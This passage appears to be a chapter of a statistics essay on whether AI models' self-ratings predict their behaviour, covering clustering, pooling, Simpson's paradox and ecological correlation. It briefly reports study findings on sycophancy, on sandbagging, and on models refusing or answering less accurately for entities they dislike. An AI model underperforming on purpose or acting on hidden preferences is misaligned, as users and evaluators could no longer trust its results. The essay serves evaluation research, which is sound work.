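Two of the study's results go beyond comparing a pair of similar questions. The researchers optimised texts and images so that models would prefer them in forced choices. These inputs also raised the models' self-rated happiness and made their responses more positive in tone, which the Center for AI Safety takes as evidence that one underlying property affects all three. But cheerful content might raise the ratings and make the responses more positive without any such property. One of the optimised texts describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread, and models described seeing kittens and smiley faces in some of the images that look like noise to people.

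When models could end a conversation, their use of that option was associated with the wellbeing measures, and they tended to end the bad experiences. A researcher could test whether a model's ratings predict which conversations it will leave. To rule out steering, the model would have to give its ratings in separate conversations, as in the sycophancy test.

### Choosing the test that gives the highest correlation

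Sceptics can reply that matching question and setting to behaviour gives researchers many ways to find a high correlation. Suppose someone tries 12 combinations of scale and setting on one model, with 54 independent observations for each, and reports only the highest correlation. If all 12 true correlations are zero, the reported one will average about .22.

When Kocielnik and colleagues compared specific questions with broad traits, they used the best scale for each test. Excluding the implicit bias test, these scales had correlations of .22, .47 and .67, which average .47 using Fisher's z. The scales they had named as most relevant in theory had correlations of .14, .19 and .67, which average .36.

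Chance can explain little of this advantage over broad traits. With about 600 observations behind each figure, taking the better of two equally good scales adds only about .02 on average. Allowing for that, a new study would probably find a value nearer .36.

The theory also leaves some freedom in choosing which scale is most relevant to each task. The main analysis uses perceived control for the card game and attitude for honesty, but an appendix reverses these pairings. Attitude had a correlation of only .02 with play in the card game. The researchers also had a theoretical reason for leaving implicit bias out of the higher pooled figure, but readers should know both figures.

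A more serious objection is that the correlations may only reflect the difference between the two versions of the questionnaire. In three of the four tests, a plot of the observations shows two separate clouds, one for each version. Suppose a model rates independent judgement at about 6 and acts on it consistently, but rates deferring to users at about 4 and does so less consistently. All 54 observations would then lie near one of two points, and r would be close to 1, even if higher ratings did not go with different behaviour among the 27 settings that share a questionnaire.

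This could also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. If models endorse unbiased sorting more than intuitive sorting but produce stereotyped results after both questionnaires, their behaviour fits the strategy they endorse less. The correlation is then strongly negative, even if stronger intentions never make a model more biased.

To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues took the difference between the ratings in the two versions of each setting and correlated it with the difference in behaviour. In the card game the correlation rose from .22 to .46, so models seemed to change their play more in settings where their stated intentions changed more. For sycophancy it fell from .47 to -.02, and for implicit bias only a weak correlation of .16 remained. The check doesn't work for honesty, because calibrated confidence and stable confidence aren't opposites. The researchers call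 their conclusion about a stable disposition on honesty provisional.

None of the four tests gives clear evidence that a questionnaire can predict behaviour in a later conversation. The card game passes the subtraction check, but its correlation in separate conversations is only .12. The association for honesty persists in separate conversations, but can't be checked by subtraction. Contreras's data don't support the case either, since restricting the requests to those that matched each trait left his average correlation at .01.

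Researchers can avoid inflated results by using some models to choose the questions and setting, and others to test them. With 11 models, they would learn little from this. Suppose they used six models to choose and tested the remaining five in separate conversations. Even with the same questions throughout, the average correlation would be about .24 if the five included both Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, and about -.11 if they included neither.

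## How many independent observations stand behind the estimate

The precision of a very small correlation depends on the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of rows. Hundreds of rows from each of five models provide plenty of information about those five but very little about any others, so the result can depend heavily on which five were tested.

### Why extra rows may add little

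Suppose a researcher sends a model the same questionable request 30 times. If the first ten responses are refusals, the eleventh probably will be too, so it adds little information. Paraphrases have the same problem, because a model that refuses a request will usually refuse a reworded version. One model's responses to different requests are also related, since the same training shaped them all. Even responses from different models are related if the request is the same, because some requests get refusals from nearly every model.

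Statisticians call a group of related rows a cluster. Lin explains that the relevant cluster depends on the study. It is the model in a comparison of many models, the prompt in a study of prompts on one model, and the run in a test of repeated runs.

Much of the current advice on this for AI evaluations comes from Miller. He divides the error in a model's average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part. In his example, answers are either right or wrong, and the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many times each question is asked.

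Miller also recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, many questions are about the same passage. Accounting for this tripled the standard error of a model's score, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions. The standard error nearly doubled for a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but grew by only 10% for another reading test.

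### The inflation factor for a correlation

The clustering of a measure is the share of its variation that lies between clusters. It equals the correlation between two rows from the same cluster. If each model has one questionnaire score, repeated in all of that model's rows, the clustering of the score is 1.

When there is no true association, the error in r comes from adding up one product per row: the predictor's distance from its average times the outcome's distance from its average, both in standard deviations. Each product has a variance of 1. Two products from the same cluster also have a covariance, equal to the clustering of the predictor times the clustering of the outcome. A cluster of m rows contains m variances and m(m-1) of these covariances. Dividing their total by m, the total for independent rows, gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of r:

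1 + (m-1) × (clustering of predictor) × (clustering of outcome)

The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by this factor, which economists call the Moulton factor when they apply it to a regression slope. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) points out that the problem grows with cluster size, so even very weak correlations within clusters can cause large errors.

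In a hypothetical study, 25 models each respond to 400 requests, and refusals have an intraclass correlation of .04 within models. The table shows how many independent observations the 10,000 rows are equivalent to for different predictors, and how many standard errors an r of .05 then lies from zero.

| Clustering of predictor | Inflation factor | Effective sample size | r = .05, in standard errors |
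|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (varies only from request to request) | 1.0 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| .10 | 2.6 | about 3,850 | 3.1 |
| .50 | 9.0 | about 1,110 | 1.7 |
| 1 (one score per model) | 17.0 | about 590 | 1.2 |

With one questionnaire score per model, collecting ten times as many responses would raise the effective sample size only from 590 to about 620. The limit is 625, the number of models divided by the outcome's intraclass correlation. Averaging each model's responses first turns the r of .05 into .25 across the 25 models, but the standard error is then about .21, so the correlation is still 1.2 standard errors from zero.

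The clustering in real data can be far higher than .04. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models made up 29% of the variation in sycophancy and 83% in one measure of honesty. For their specific self-reports, the shares ranged from 12% to 66%. If they had pooled all 594 rows for honesty, 54 from each of 11 models, and the self-report had a clustering of .40, those rows would have been worth about 32 independent ones. They avoided this by calculating a separate correlation for each model.

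Clustering can also make the usual standard error too large. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulated 40 clusters of ten rows in which the outcome's errors had an intraclass correlation of .77. The true variance of the slope was 7.94 times the usual estimate when the predictor was constant within each cluster, but only 0.23 times the usual estimate when the predictor varied only within clusters and had the same average in each. Researchers therefore can't correct a p-value by dividing the number of rows by a standard figure, because the right correction depends on how the predictor varies within and between clusters.

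### A published example

In *AMEL*, 12 models judged 63 items, such as pieces of code and forum comments, after histories of 5 to 50 "yes" or "no" verdicts. The study averaged ten runs of each combination of model, item and history into one cell, then compared each cell with the model's verdict on the same item without a history. This left 8,387 cells.

Averaging accounted for the repeated runs, but cells that shared an item were still related. About 6.6% of the variation lay between items, and there were about 133 cells per item. The inflation factor is 1 + 132 × .066, or 9.7, so the 8,387 cells carried roughly as much information as 870 independent ones.

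An r of .03 in data like these would be 2.7 standard errors above zero, and clearly significant, with 8,387 independent cells. With only 870, it would be 0.9 standard errors above zero, which could easily be chance.

However, the formula in *AMEL* is for a mean. It equals the formula for a correlation when the predictor's clustering is 1, so the drop from 2.7 to 0.9 applies to a predictor that is constant for each item, such as the item's length.

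In the study, after histories with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts, the length of the history had a rank correlation of -.055 with the shift in the model's verdict (p = .004, about 2,800 cells). The ordinary p-value is roughly right here because the study tested every item with every length of history, so length had almost no clustering by item. Applying the formula for a mean would reduce the 2,800 cells to about 730, and the correlation would no longer be significant. The ordinary p-value would be too small, however, if the effect of length differed from item to item or from model to model. The correlation is also tiny, and the study ran four such tests.

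The figure of 870 also does not account for clustering by model. Only 2.6% of the variation lay between models, a smaller share than between items, but each model had about 700 cells, so clustering by model lowers the effective sample size more than clustering by item does. On its own it would reduce the effective sample size to about 440, and together with clustering by item to about 300. Clustering by model matters for conclusions about new models, but can be ignored for conclusions about what these 12 models do with new items.

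Even for new items, 870 is a rough guide. The study also resampled whole items to get an interval for its main effect, a shift of -0.17 standard deviations. That interval, from -0.21 to -0.13, is about as wide as 2,400 independent cells would give.

### When the models are related

Models may not be independent of one another either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of .77 between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on estimating quantities. In one condition, errors on the same item correlated at .91 between two answers from the same model and at .59 between answers from different models.

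These correlations mostly reflect the items. They are a good reason not to count three models' answers to a misleading question as three independent answers. They matter less for a correlation across models, because an error that every model makes doesn't change how the models compare with one another. For that kind of correlation, the problem is groups of models that differ from the rest in the same way. If four models from one developer all describe themselves as unusually bold and refuse unusually rarely, they are closer to one observation than to four.

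The evidence on such families is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they shared none of these traits. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

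To be safe, researchers can treat each family as a cluster. Suppose 25 models come from ten families of similar size, and half of the variation in both self-ratings and refusals lies between families. The inflation factor is about 1.4, so the 25 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. A correlation would have to reach about .47, instead of .40, to be significant.

### Remedies and their limits

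The simplest remedy is to average each model's responses and correlate the averages, as Contreras did. Lin considers this a good first choice when the question is about the models themselves, and notes that it gives the same result as more complicated methods when each model has the same number of responses. But it discards all information about variation within each model.

Cluster-robust standard errors use all the rows. The calculation adds up the products within each cluster and estimates the error from the size of these sums. Researchers don't have to know how the rows within a cluster are related, but the clusters must be independent of one another and there must be enough of them. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests can give significant results far too often when these conditions aren't met. They recommend also trying the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets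 by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' residuals (the parts of the outcome that the regression doesn't explain). Lin considers the ordinary version risky with fewer than about 20 clusters, though the number depends on the data. He advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models.

Clustering standard errors by model can make an interval much wider. Kocielnik and colleagues give an interval of .39 to .53 for the correlation between intention and sycophancy in the same conversation. When they ran a regression on the same data with standard errors clustered by model, the comparable slope was .53, with an interval of .09 to .98, more than six times as wide. The two methods weight the models differently, so they don't estimate exactly the same thing. With only 11 models, even the wider interval may be too narrow.

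A mixed model with crossed effects can handle clustering by model and by item at the same time. It estimates how much each model and each item differs from the average, and separates these differences from the remaining noise. It suits data like those in *AMEL*, where every model judged the same items. Lin suggests using at least 20 models so that the estimate of how much they differ is stable.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a mixed model to extend Miller's methods from two language models to any number. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. His first attempt allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions, which gave a comparison a standard error of .0157 instead of .0130. In an early simulation, the software estimated that there was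 no clustering even though he had built some in. His method treats the six models as the only ones of interest, so its standard errors don't cover uncertainty about other models.

A basic mixed model fits a separate average refusal rate for each AI model but the same slope between self-ratings and refusals for all of them. If the slope differs between AI models, the standard error will be too small unless the researcher lets the slope vary as well.

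Researchers can also resample whole models. In a study of 25 models, they draw 25 models at random, allowing repeats, and take all the rows for each. They calculate the correlation, repeat this thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Kocielnik and colleagues did this with their 11 models to check whether character descriptions had raised the correlation for sycophancy in separate conversations. The increase was .16. It was just significant by the ordinary interval, which ran from .00 to .32, but the resampled interval ran from -.05 to .35 and so included zero.

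Lin recommends resampling as a check but not as a remedy for having few models, because it can only reuse the models in the study. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of a model's accuracy and found that both the standard intervals and the resampled ones were too narrow. Even with 100 independent questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors also failed in small samples. The replacements they recommend are for accuracy scores and don't carry over directly to correlations, but a correlation's interval resampled from a dozen models may also be too narrow.

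### What a non-significant result means

If 25 models are independent and r is .09, the 95% interval runs from about -.32 to .47. This result is compatible with no association, but also with a correlation of .40, which would make self-ratings quite useful for choosing between models, or with one of -.30, which would make them misleading.

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no association. With 25 models, it occurs 95% of the time if the true correlation is zero and about 49% of the time if it is .40. The result is therefore about twice as likely under zero as under .40, which is weak evidence for zero over .40. It is convincing evidence only against much stronger correlations, such as .60, where a non-significant result occurs about 10% of the time.

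The same caution applies after a correction for clustering. In the r = .03 example, reducing 8,387 cells to 870 removes the evidence for an association but does not provide evidence against one.

Finding a significant correlation for one model and a non-significant one for another doesn't show that the models differ. With 54 independent observations per model, an r of .30 is significant and an r of .20 is not, but the difference between them is only about half its standard error.

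### Pooling correlations from different models

Kocielnik and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each model and combined them with fixed-effect pooling, which weights each correlation by its number of observations minus three. On the scale of Fisher's z, the standard error of the average is one divided by the square root of the total weight. With 77 correlations from about 54 observations each, the total weight is 77 × 51, or 3,927, and the standard error is .016. The pooled correlation of .25 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of .22 to .28.

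This interval assumes either that all the correlations have the same true value, or that the reader cares only about the average for these particular models and tests. The data rule out a single true value. Each model's correlation combines about 378 observations, so if the true value were .25 for every model, nearly all 11 results should have fallen between about .15 and .34. They ranged from -.53 to .75. If the observations are independent, the narrow interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average for these 11 models on these four tests, but not how much the models differ.

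Random-effects pooling treats the models in a study as a sample from a wider population of models, each with its own true correlation. The standard deviation of these true correlations, usually written τ (tau), adds to the uncertainty. If every model supplies about the same amount of data, the standard error of the average is

√((τ² + s²) / k)

where s is the standard error of one model's correlation and k is the number of models. More data per model reduce s but not τ, so once s is small, only more models make the average more precise.

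The published results allow a rough calculation. Kocielnik and colleagues give the correlations for the four highest and two lowest models, and the other five must lie between 0 and .38. On the scale of Fisher's z, τ is therefore about .45, compared with about .05 for s. If the 11 models were a random sample, the average correlation across all such models would have a 95% interval from about -.05 to .51. Under that assumption, the study hasn't established that the average is above zero.

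A buyer who is considering a new model needs a prediction interval, the range in which that model's own true correlation will probably fall. Its width depends on τ as well as on the uncertainty about the average:

average ± t × √(τ² + (standard error of the average)²)

Here t is about 2.2 because there are only 11 models. Converted back to r, the result is roughly -.66 to .86. This estimate is crude because it assumes the true correlations follow a normal distribution, and 11 models are too few to check that. But it fits the range of observed results much better than .22 to .28 does.

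| Question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| What is the average for these 11 models on these tests? | .22 to .28 |
| What is the average for all models like these? | about -.05 to .51 |
| What is the correlation for one new model? | about -.66 to .86 |

Testing 100 models with the same spread would narrow the interval for the average to about .16 to .33. The prediction interval would still run from about -.57 to .82, because the models would differ as much as before. A new test would add uncertainty, because the study's seven combinations of test and questionnaire scale varied about as much as the models did, with pooled correlations from -.59 to .67.

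Correlations can also vary between models in this way when the pooled correlation is very small. Suppose a large study finds an average of .03 with an interval from .02 to .04, and τ is .10. The correlation for a new model could then be anywhere from about -.17 to .22. It would be negative in about 38% of models, and a buyer who relied on the average would use the self-ratings in the wrong direction for those models.

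When models differ this much, thousands more responses from the models already studied are of little use to someone buying a different one. Even 54 independent observations of the new model would be more useful. If they gave an r of .25, the interval for that model would run from about -.02 to .49, much narrower than any interval the other 11 models can provide.

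## Whether the association holds within groups or only between them

If each model is treated as a group, a within-group association means that a model's behaviour changes when its self-ratings change, and a between-group association means that models that rate themselves higher than other models also behave differently from them. Observations of a single model can only be used to test for a within-group association. The two associations can differ in strength and even in direction. A pooled r mixes them, so it can be close to zero when neither of them is.

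### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91%) | 680 of 700 (97%) |
| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
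| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each faculty but at a lower rate overall, because three times as many women as men applied to Faculty B, which rejects most applicants. The correlation between being male and being admitted is .08 in the combined data, -.12 in Faculty A and -.13 in Faculty B. So a very small correlation in combined data can have the opposite sign from the correlation within every group.

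Knowing the facts doesn't always help people see this. Kievit and colleagues describe experiments in which participants correctly identified that women applied more often to the stricter school and did better than men in both schools, but still concluded that the university discriminated against women.

An association may also disappear within the groups without reversing. Weinberger's *Simpson's Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination* counts this as Simpson's paradox too, along with associations that appear only within the groups.

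A group can be a set of repeated measurements of one individual. People who work faster than others on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, AI models that describe themselves as cautious might refuse less often than other models, even if each model refuses more often in settings where it describes itself as more cautious.

### Robinson's warning about averages

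The best-known warning against confusing the two levels is the sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. It used the 1930 US census, which counted about 16% of Black people and 3% of white people aged ten or over as illiterate. Being Black and being illiterate correlated at .20 across individuals. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at .77 across the 48 states and at .95 across the Census Bureau's nine larger regions.

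For immigrants, the state and regional averages gave the wrong direction. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States, a correlation of .12. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (r = -.53), and so did the nine regions (r = -.62). Immigrants mostly lived in places where the native-born population was unusually literate.

Sociologists at the time often used data on areas to study crime or voting, because they had no data on individuals. Robinson concluded that this was invalid, and the mistake is now called the ecological fallacy. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, notes that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described it in 1939, and that it applies even to the individuals whose data went into the averages.

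Contreras's correlation of .40 for verbosity, for example, compares different models' averages, so it doesn't show whether a given model is wordier in the conversations where it describes itself as wordier.

### The two parts of a pooled correlation

Robinson also published an equation linking the correlations at the different levels. To see where it comes from, split each value into its group's average and its deviation from that average. Deviations within a group add up to zero, so multiplying them by a group average contributes nothing to the total covariance. The total is therefore the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two measures gives

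r = √(B₁B₂) × r(between) + √((1-B₁)(1-B₂)) × r(within)

Here B₁ is the clustering of the predictor, the share of its variance that lies between groups, and B₂ is the same share for the outcome. The between-group correlation is the correlation of the group averages, weighted by group size, and the within-group correlation is the correlation of deviations from those averages.

In an invented example, 25 models each rate their own caution in 400 settings, and researchers record how often they refuse requests in each setting. Differences between models account for 10% of the variance in both measures. The between-group correlation is -.80 and the within-group correlation is .10. The pooled correlation is then

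.10 × (-.80) + .90 × .10 = -.08 + .09 = .01

The overall correlation of .01 combines a strong negative association between models with a weak positive one within them. A buyer looking for a model that refuses more could compare the models' average self-ratings and choose one that describes itself as *less* cautious. A developer who wanted to know in which settings its own model refuses more would find a weak association in the expected direction. Someone who saw only the .01 would miss both associations, and could use an equivalence test with bounds of ±.05 to conclude that the link between self-rated caution and refusals is too small to matter.

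Conversely, many different combinations of within-group and between-group correlations produce the same pooled correlation. In the table, groups again account for 10% of the variance in each measure.

| Between groups | Within groups | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | .05 | .05 |
| .50 | .00 | .05 |
| .95 | -.05 | .05 |
| -.40 | .10 | .05 |

The share of variance that lies between groups determines how much each level contributes to the pooled correlation. If groups accounted for half of the variance in both measures in the first example, the pooled correlation would be -.35 instead of .01, with the same correlations at each level. Two studies can therefore report very different pooled correlations just because one tested a more varied set of models.

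When the predictor has only one value per group, B₁ is 1 and the within-group part disappears. The pooled correlation is then the between-group correlation times the square root of the outcome's clustering. This is why the self-ratings in an earlier example had a row-level correlation of only .20, even though they matched the models' averages perfectly.

### Confidence and reasoning in eight languages

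*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a very large gap between the within-group and between-group associations. The study examined how much AI models depend on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were given the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, including English and Yoruba.

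After a model answered, the researchers altered its reasoning, for example by replacing a single word with its opposite, and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on the reasoning, which the paper treats as a form of faithfulness. The researchers then compared the size of the fall with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its answer before the change.

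On questions that mainly test knowledge, models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. The correlation between average confidence and average reliance across the eight languages was -.97 when a word was swapped. Among answers in the same language, the correlation was -.01. A less confident answer in Swahili depended no more on the reasoning than a more confident one.

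The researchers repeated the comparison for 216 combinations of reliance measure, alteration, confidence measure and type of question. The absolute correlation averaged .47 between languages and .06 within them, and the within-language value was below .10 in 76% of the combinations.

Resck and colleagues see no contradiction in this. Within languages, the association mostly disappears but doesn't reverse. They propose that models know less in languages with little training text, so they can recall fewer answers and have to work out more of them. A cause that acts on a whole language should produce an association between languages but none between individual answers in the same language.

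The contrast is convincing, but the .47 is less impressive than it looks, because with only eight points, two unrelated measures would have an average absolute correlation of about .31 by chance. On knowledge questions, the between-language correlations averaged only .24 to .28 for the model's confidence in its reasoning, compared with .55 to .64 for its confidence in its answer.

The correlation of -.97 comes from the setting where confidence accounted for most of the effect of language, so it is probably among the strongest of the 216 results. Its 95% interval would run from about -.99 to -.84 if the eight languages were independent. Most of the variation comes from two of them, Swahili and Yoruba. These two differ from the others in other ways besides the amount of available text, and eight languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

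The within-language correlation of -.01 also has limits. In English, 93% of valid answers had a probability above .99, which leaves little variation in confidence to correlate with anything. The correlation also adjusts only for each language's average and still pools four models and several subjects, so a positive association in some models could offset a negative one in others.

If languages accounted for 1% of the variance in both measures, the pooled correlation would be about -.02. That number wouldn't help someone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The results for each language are more helpful. A one-word mistake noticeably changed the answer's probability for 4% of knowledge answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, so the written reasoning matters more often in Yoruba. But low confidence wouldn't help the monitor find the Yoruba answers that depended on the reasoning.

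### Preferences and behaviour in five models

Averages can also make a tiny effect look large without changing its direction. The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models act on their preferences without being told to. If they don't, that would rule out one way sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test) could arise.

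The researchers tested five leading models from two providers, which they call Models A to E, on 72 entities that a user might donate money to. They showed each model every pair of entities five times and asked which had the more positive impact on the world. From the choices they calculated a chess-style Elo score for each entity. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with rank correlations of .91 or .92.

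The researchers then measured behaviour in separate conversations, so the preference questions could not influence it. For donation advice, the model chose between two entities for a user who had won $1,000, or divided $100,000 among 36 entities. For accuracy, it answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ reading test. The user said a correct answer would win a prize for a named entity. The researchers paired every entity with all 9,427 questions in the main set and 3,270 more in a second set.

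To get enough usable answers, the researchers used prompts that made each reply begin with a statement of compliance. They reran some tests without that opening and counted the attempts needed to get a valid answer. The table gives the rank correlation of preference with each outcome. For refusals, a positive number means more failed attempts for less-preferred entities.

| Model | Choice between two entities | Division of $100,000 | Refusals of donation advice | Refusals of BoolQ questions | Accuracy, 9,427 questions | Accuracy, 3,270 questions |
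|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .91 | .57 | no refusals | .15 | .21 |
| B | .96 | .80 | .76 | no refusals | .55 | .38 |
| C | .98 | .90 | .83 | .69 | .64 | .59 |
| D | .98 | .90 | .66 | -.54 | -.24 | -.29 |
| E | .98 | .90 | .81 | .23 | -.10 | .07 |

The results for donation advice are very strong, but they need not mean much, because a model that judges which entity does more good has almost answered the question of where to donate. The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse according to preference. All five models had more failed attempts at donation advice when the pair included less-preferred entities. When Models C, D and E refused to choose between their favourite entities, they nearly always called it a personal decision, but they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time for their least-preferred ones.

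The association between preference and accuracy varied by model. Models B and C were more accurate for entities they preferred, and both results held in the second set of questions. Model D was slightly less accurate for preferred entities, though only the result from the second set met the preset significance threshold. Models A and E showed no significant association. Before collecting the data, Slama and colleagues decided to call a positive result in two models weak evidence of a general pattern. The five correlations in the main set average .20 but range from -.24 to .64.

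They also had the models carry out longer tasks with tools, including web research and computer security puzzles, on behalf of each model's five most and five least preferred entities. They found no significant differences, but they could easily have missed a small effect. Even in the larger of the two tests, which had 2,650 runs per model, the standard error of a difference in success rates could be as high as two percentage points if the runs were independent.

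### How averaging turns .01 into .64

For Model C, the correlation of .64 corresponds to a tiny difference in accuracy. The model answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for the least-preferred entities and 89.5% for the most-preferred. Slama and colleagues put the difference at about 64 correct answers out of 9,427, or roughly one in 150.

The correlation for individual answers follows from these figures. With about 89% of answers correct, the standard deviation of a single answer, scored 0 or 1, is .31. If half of the entities had an accuracy of 88.9% and the other half 89.5%, the correlation would be half the gap divided by .31, or about .01. It would be about .006 if their accuracies were spread evenly across that range, and lower if most were near the middle.

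The formula for the long run, r√k / √(1 + (k-1)c), shows what happens when one adds up k answers for each entity. Suppose that preference has the same correlation with every answer, that all questions are equally hard, and that nothing else about an entity affects accuracy, so that c equals r². With 9,427 questions, a correlation of .005 grows to .44 and one of .01 grows to .70. The observed .64 lies between them, and a correlation of .0086 would produce it exactly. (It is a rank correlation, so the comparison is approximate.)

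This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If other features of the entities, such as how familiar their names are, raised c from .0001 to .001, a correlation of .01 would grow only to .30. But every entity got the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel out in comparisons between entities. The researchers also repeated the test and took each entity's median accuracy. Both steps remove noise that the formula leaves in, so an even smaller correlation could produce the .64.

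The association is probably smaller. When Slama and colleagues compared only Model C's five favourite entities with its five least favourite, the logistic regression gave a coefficient of .02, or a difference of about 0.2 percentage points at 89% accuracy.

The equation for a pooled correlation leads to the same conclusion. Each entity has a single preference score, so the pooled correlation is .64 times the square root of the proportion of variance in answer correctness that the entities account for. For the result to be .01, that proportion would have to be only about 0.02%. The rest of the variance depends on the question and on chance.

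The same gap appears in the refusals, but it is smaller. Across entities, Model C's preferences correlated at .83 with its failed attempts at donation advice. In a regression on 15,336 individual requests, the preference scores for both entities and their interaction explained 11% of the variance in the number of attempts, equivalent to a correlation of .33.

### Which number answers which question

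Both figures for Model C are correct, but they suit different questions. The correlation of .64 is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know whether the model's accuracy varies systematically with its preferences. The pattern was consistent across 72 entities, and a second set of questions reproduced it. Given the preference scores of two entities, one could correctly say which had the higher accuracy over the whole test about 72% of the time.

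For a user who wants help with one question, the relevant figure is the difference of 0.6 percentage points. Mentioning an entity that Model C dislikes would lead to one extra mistake in about 150 questions. The choice of entity may matter less than whether the prompt mentions one at all, because Model C was more accurate with an entity in the prompt than without one.

The .64 gives someone worried about sandbagging a reason to investigate further, but a difference of 0.6 points is not a reason to distrust Model C's score on this test. The .64 doesn't prove that preference caused the difference, since preferred entities may differ from the others in ways that affect the answers. Neither figure predicts what a sixth model would do.

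Averages are the right data when the decision is about groups. *Ecological Correlation*, a web page, gives the example of smoking's effect on public health, which is better understood from smoking and lung cancer rates in whole populations than from correlations across individual smokers. Similarly, a buyer chooses a model for thousands of requests, so the relevant correlation is the one between models' averages.

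*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* warns against assuming that associations between individuals are always closer to the truth than associations between groups. In the language study, someone who looked only at individual answers within each language would have missed the main finding.

The distinction also explains how two different correlations for self-reports could both be correct. Contreras found a mean correlation of .09 across different models, while Kocielnik and colleagues found .25 across settings of the same model. A model's self-ratings could follow changes in its own behaviour without showing how it differs from other models.

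### Separating the levels in a regression

When the predictor varies within groups, researchers can estimate both associations from the same data. They calculate the predictor's average for each group, subtract it from every row in that group, and enter the average and the deviation as two separate predictors:

outcome = a + b₁ × (group average) + b₂ × (deviation from group average) + group term + error

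The coefficient b₁ is the between-group slope and b₂ is the within-group slope. The group term allows for other differences between groups, as in the mixed models already described.

In the invented example of self-rated caution, if both measures have a standard deviation of 1, the slope is -.80 between models and .10 within them. A model whose average self-rating is one unit higher than another's refuses .80 units less. Within a model, a setting where the self-rating is one unit higher has .10 units more refusals. An ordinary regression with the original self-rating as its only predictor would blend these slopes into one of .01. A mixed-effects regression with the same predictor would blend them differently, usually giving a slope much closer to the within-model one when each model has many observations, and so would hide the negative association between models.

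Researchers should also test whether b₁ and b₂ differ. If the difference is small and precisely estimated, a single slope is an adequate summary. Often the between-group slope will be too uncertain to show whether they differ, because its precision depends on the number of groups. With 25 independent models and 400 independent settings for each, the 95% interval would be about -.91 to -.59 for the between-group correlation of -.80, and .08 to .12 for the within-group correlation of .10. With only five models, the interval around -.80 would be about -.99 to .28, so even the direction of the correlation would be uncertain.

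Each model's averages need to be based on enough rows. If each model had only three settings, its average self-rating and average refusal rate would still contain much of the variation from setting to setting, which would shift the estimated between-group slope towards the within-group one.

A row can belong to several groups at once, such as a model, a language and a task. Subtracting each model's average removes the differences between models, but the deviations still include differences between languages. Researchers must therefore choose groups that match their question, and may need averages and deviations for more than one kind of group. The within-group slope can also differ between groups, so plotting each group's data is worthwhile before relying on a single b₂.

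Working with deviations from group means helps identify causes because anything constant within a group, such as a model's size or developer, can't produce an association among the deviations. But a confounder that varies from row to row, as task difficulty usually does, can still produce one.

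## Whether task difficulty produces, hides or reverses the association

Hard tasks tend to lower both a model's confidence and its success rate, so the two can correlate even if confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones among equally hard tasks. In an invented example, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 65% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Its average confidence is two points lower on the hard tasks, and its confidence ratings over all tasks have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Difficulty then has a correlation of -.40 with confidence and -.30 with success. If nothing else connects confidence and success, the correlation between them is .12 over all tasks, which is the product of those two correlations, and zero within each half.

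### Partial correlation

A partial correlation removes the straight-line influence of difficulty from both measures. Researchers predict confidence from difficulty and success from difficulty, then correlate the parts that these predictions miss. Let r be the raw correlation, a the correlation of difficulty with the predictor, and b its correlation with the outcome. If every measure has a standard deviation of 1, the leftover parts have variances of 1 - a² and 1 - b², and their covariance is r - ab. The partial correlation is therefore

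(r - ab) / √((1 - a²)(1 - b²))

The table gives three results, all for invented data.

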